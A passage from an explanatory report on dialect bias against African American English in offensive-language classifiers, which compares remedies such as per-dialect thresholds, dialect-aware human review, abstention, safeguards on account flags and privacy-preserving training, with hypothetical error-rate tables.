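The classifiers in the table are now old, and there appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the comparison on a current language model. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* recommends a newer method, counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which trains a model to give the same answer when only the dialect of a text changes. The paper reports that this reduces bias when models rate the character of tweet writers, which is a different task from judging offence. An operator could build the training pairs from its own messages, but should keep them separate from the matched pairs in the audit, or the classifier may pass only because it has learned those pairs.

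*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tries activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal numbers while it processes a text, without retraining it. Buyers who use a model only through a supplier's service usually can't do this. Their remaining option is the written policy they give the model, but Chance and Chang found that definitions in a prompt changed how models justified a decision more than they changed the decision itself.

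### A separate threshold for each dialect

Ghimire found the gap at nearly every threshold, so moving a single shared threshold doesn't close it. An operator could instead set a higher threshold for texts that a dialect estimator classifies as AAE. Whether this helps depends on the cause of the errors.

In the hypothetical test from the start, we assume that the scores of inoffensive and offensive texts within each dialect follow two normal curves of equal width.

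| Texts and threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard variety | 3% | 20% |
| AAE scores too high by a fixed amount, shared threshold | 12% | 6% |
| AAE scores too high by a fixed amount, own threshold | 3% | 20% |
| AAE scores separate abuse poorly, shared threshold | 12% | 20% |
| AAE scores separate abuse poorly, own threshold | 3% | 45% |

If the classifier only adds a fixed amount to every AAE score, a higher threshold for AAE texts removes the gap without leaving AAE writers worse off than others. If it is worse at telling offensive AAE from harmless AAE, equalising the false positive rates more than doubles the missed abuse. Per 1,000 AAE texts, there would be 81 fewer wrong flags and 25 more missed insults, many of them probably aimed at other AAE speakers. A threshold that halves the false positive rate for AAE, to 6%, would miss 32% of the abuse.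 The auditor can tell the two cases apart before changing anything, because a fixed excess in the scores also makes the false negative rate for AAE unusually low.

Halevy and colleagues tested a related method in which a general classifier judged every tweet. If it flagged a tweet that the dialect estimator rated at least 60% likely to be AAE, a second classifier trained on AAE made the final decision. On the Founta collection, false positives on AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, and missed abuse rose from 0.1% to 1.6%. But the test set had only about 17 inoffensive AAE tweets, so the drop in false positives amounted to less than one tweet per run.

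Three of the 17 remaining errors were abusive tweets that the estimator had wrongly labelled as AAE. Two of these were abuse of Black people that the general classifier had caught but the AAE classifier missed. People could also imitate AAE spelling to get a more lenient judgement.

### Review by people who know the dialect

Human reviewers who understand the texts can remove wrong flags without any change to the classifier. If reviewers in the hypothetical test overturn 90% of the wrong flags in both dialects, the false positive rates fall to 0.3% for the standard variety and 1.2% for AAE. If they know only the standard variety and overturn just half of the wrong flags on AAE texts, the standard variety's rate is still 0.3%, but the AAE rate is 6%. Both groups receive fewer wrong flags than without review, but the ratio between their rates grows from four to twenty.

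An operator can send AAE texts to reviewers who know the dialect without using a dialect label. Moderators can forward any text they don't fully understand, and users who appeal can ask for a reviewer who knows their dialect. The queue should not show the classifier's score, which could influence the reviewer. The operator should also mix in some texts with known answers, to measure how many wrong flags the reviewers uphold and how many correct ones they overturn.

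Reviewers who read only flagged posts can't find the abuse a classifier misses. Lowering the threshold shows them more posts, but their workload grows much faster than the share of abuse they catch. In the Nigerian study, a tenfold increase in reading, to about 92,000 tweets a day, would raise the share of hateful tweets caught only from 60% to 76%.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar text

A system could also send texts that are unlike the classifier's training data to a human reviewer. It could detect these texts by the low probability a language model assigns to their words, or it could treat scores close to the threshold as uncertain. Relying on near-threshold scores would miss many errors, because a classifier that has learned to associate AAE with abuse may give a harmless AAE text a very high score.

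Suppose the system abstains on 30% of AAE texts and 5% of standard ones. In the hypothetical test, people would then have to read 300 AAE texts and 450 standard ones. If the platform holds these posts until someone reads them, AAE writers wait far more often. If it publishes them immediately, abuse in AAE stays up longer. An abstention is also a clue about dialect, because 40% of the texts the system abstains on are in AAE, compared with 10% of all texts. The operator should therefore not store abstentions with the account. There appears to be no published test of whether abstention narrows a dialect gap in offensive language detection.

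### Safeguards for account records

Even if the classifier never improves, an operator can prevent a false record by counting a flag against an account only after a person has upheld it. In the five-flag example, if reviewers overturned 90% of the wrong flags, the platform would suspend about 11 in a million harmless AAE writers instead of 18.4%, assuming independent errors. The real figure would be higher, because a reviewer who misreads someone's favourite phrase is likely to misread it every time. A different reviewer who knows the dialect should therefore reread all the posts behind a suspension before it takes effect.

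The rule has to cover raw scores too. If an operator stops counting unreviewed flags but still lets average scores influence an account's reach, the dialect gap still affects how accounts are treated.

Expiry dates on flags limit the damage from errors that reviewers miss. An unreviewed flag only puts a post in a queue, so it can expire as soon as someone has dealt with the post. Upheld flags need to last longer, though any period has drawbacks. For example, if they last 90 days, a person who posts one abusive message a month never has more than about three on record, and so never reaches a limit of five.

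Deleting a flag's row after a successful appeal may not be enough, because other values may depend on it. Recalculating a reputation score from the remaining flags each time is safest, since a running total can still include the erased flag. The operator should also correct the label in any future training set and notify outside companies that received the flag. Before erasing an overturned flag, the operator should copy the flagged text and the outcome to an audit file without the account name, because overturned flags are among the best evidence of a classifier's errors.

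These safeguards rest on arithmetic and on how databases work. No published experiment appears to have compared users' records with and without them.

### Fairness without a dialect file on every user

Many of these remedies, like the audit, require knowing which texts are in dialect. Users rarely state this, so the operator has to infer it, which also means inferring something about the writer. The remedies differ in how many such inferences they require. A separate threshold for dialect requires one for every live message. The method that Halevy and colleagues tested requires one only for flagged messages (1,151 of the 10,000 in the hypothetical test), and the system can discard it immediately. When a language model does the moderating, keeping the label out of the prompt may also avoid added bias, since Bui and colleagues found that explicitly labeling people as German dialect speakers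 usually made the models more biased.

A platform can test for a dialect gap without guessing anyone's dialect by recruiting volunteers who agree to share messages and say which are in dialect. Detecting a gap of 6.2 points, the size found in GeoOLID, would take about 160 people per dialect with five inoffensive messages each. A panel only measures the gap, so closing it takes a separate remedy. Volunteers may also write differently from other users, and people whom a platform has wrongly suspended may not want to help it.

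Training methods such as adversarial training need dialect labels only for the training texts. The operator can remove account names from those texts and delete the labels afterwards. The finished classifier makes no explicit guess about users. The results so far don't show that labelling live messages works better. False positives fell by 3.3 points with adversarial training and by 4.6 points with the separate AAE classifier, but the second figure is based on about 17 tweets. The training file still contains guesses about the people who wrote the texts, and the classifier's representation still has traces of dialect.

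Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, tried to do without such labels. They predicted whether readers would find answers on the question site Stack Exchange helpful, and used the answerers' "About me" texts in place of labels for traits such as gender or country. Their method finds the directions in a model's representation that vary most closely with these self-descriptions, then subtracts them:

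new representation = old representation − its component along those directions

This sometimes left smaller gaps between groups than the same procedure with explicit labels, but may have reduced accuracy. The operator needs the profiles only to find the directions, not to judge new texts. But a self-description is personal data and can reveal more than a dialect label. The method also removes whatever the profiles mention, which may not include dialect. Nobody appears to have tested it on offensive language.

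Federated learning lets an operator train a classifier without collecting users' texts. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the model changes to a server, which averages them. In *A Federated Learning Approach to Privacy Preserving Offensive Language Identification*, Zampieri, Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2024) found that fusing separately trained models beat their baselines on four English datasets, including OLID. In *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities*, Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues (2024) simulated four devices on one machine, each holding a few sentences in Afrikaans or Russian about one group targeted by hate speech. With nine training sentences per group, federated learning raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.06 compared with training each model alone. With three, the change ranged from −0.14 to +0.11.

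Both results concern how well models detect abuse, so a dialect gap could remain. Someone also has to label the texts on each device, and wrong labels do the same damage there as on a server. Attackers may recover training data from the updates that devices send, as Goswami and colleagues warn. If real devices were grouped by community for training, a user's group could reveal which community they belong to.

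A cautious operator could measure the dialect gap on a panel of people who have consented, use dialect labels only in training, and apply record safeguards to everyone. The table shows which step between training data and user each remedy addresses, and where it needs a dialect label.

| Remedy | Link it repairs | Where it needs a dialect label |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling by people who know the dialect | Unrepresentative data | Training texts |
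| Sampling beyond slur lists | Unrepresentative data | Only to check the sample |
| Adversarial or debiased training | Unequal errors | Training texts |
| Filtering, or learning several aspects | Unequal errors | Only to test the result |
| Separate thresholds | Unequal errors | Every live message |
| Review of flags, or abstaining | Unequal errors | Only to test the result |
| Expiry, and erasure after appeal | Flags stored by account | Nowhere |
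| Counting only upheld flags | A judgement about the person | Nowhere |
| Rereading all the posts before a suspension | A consequence | Nowhere |
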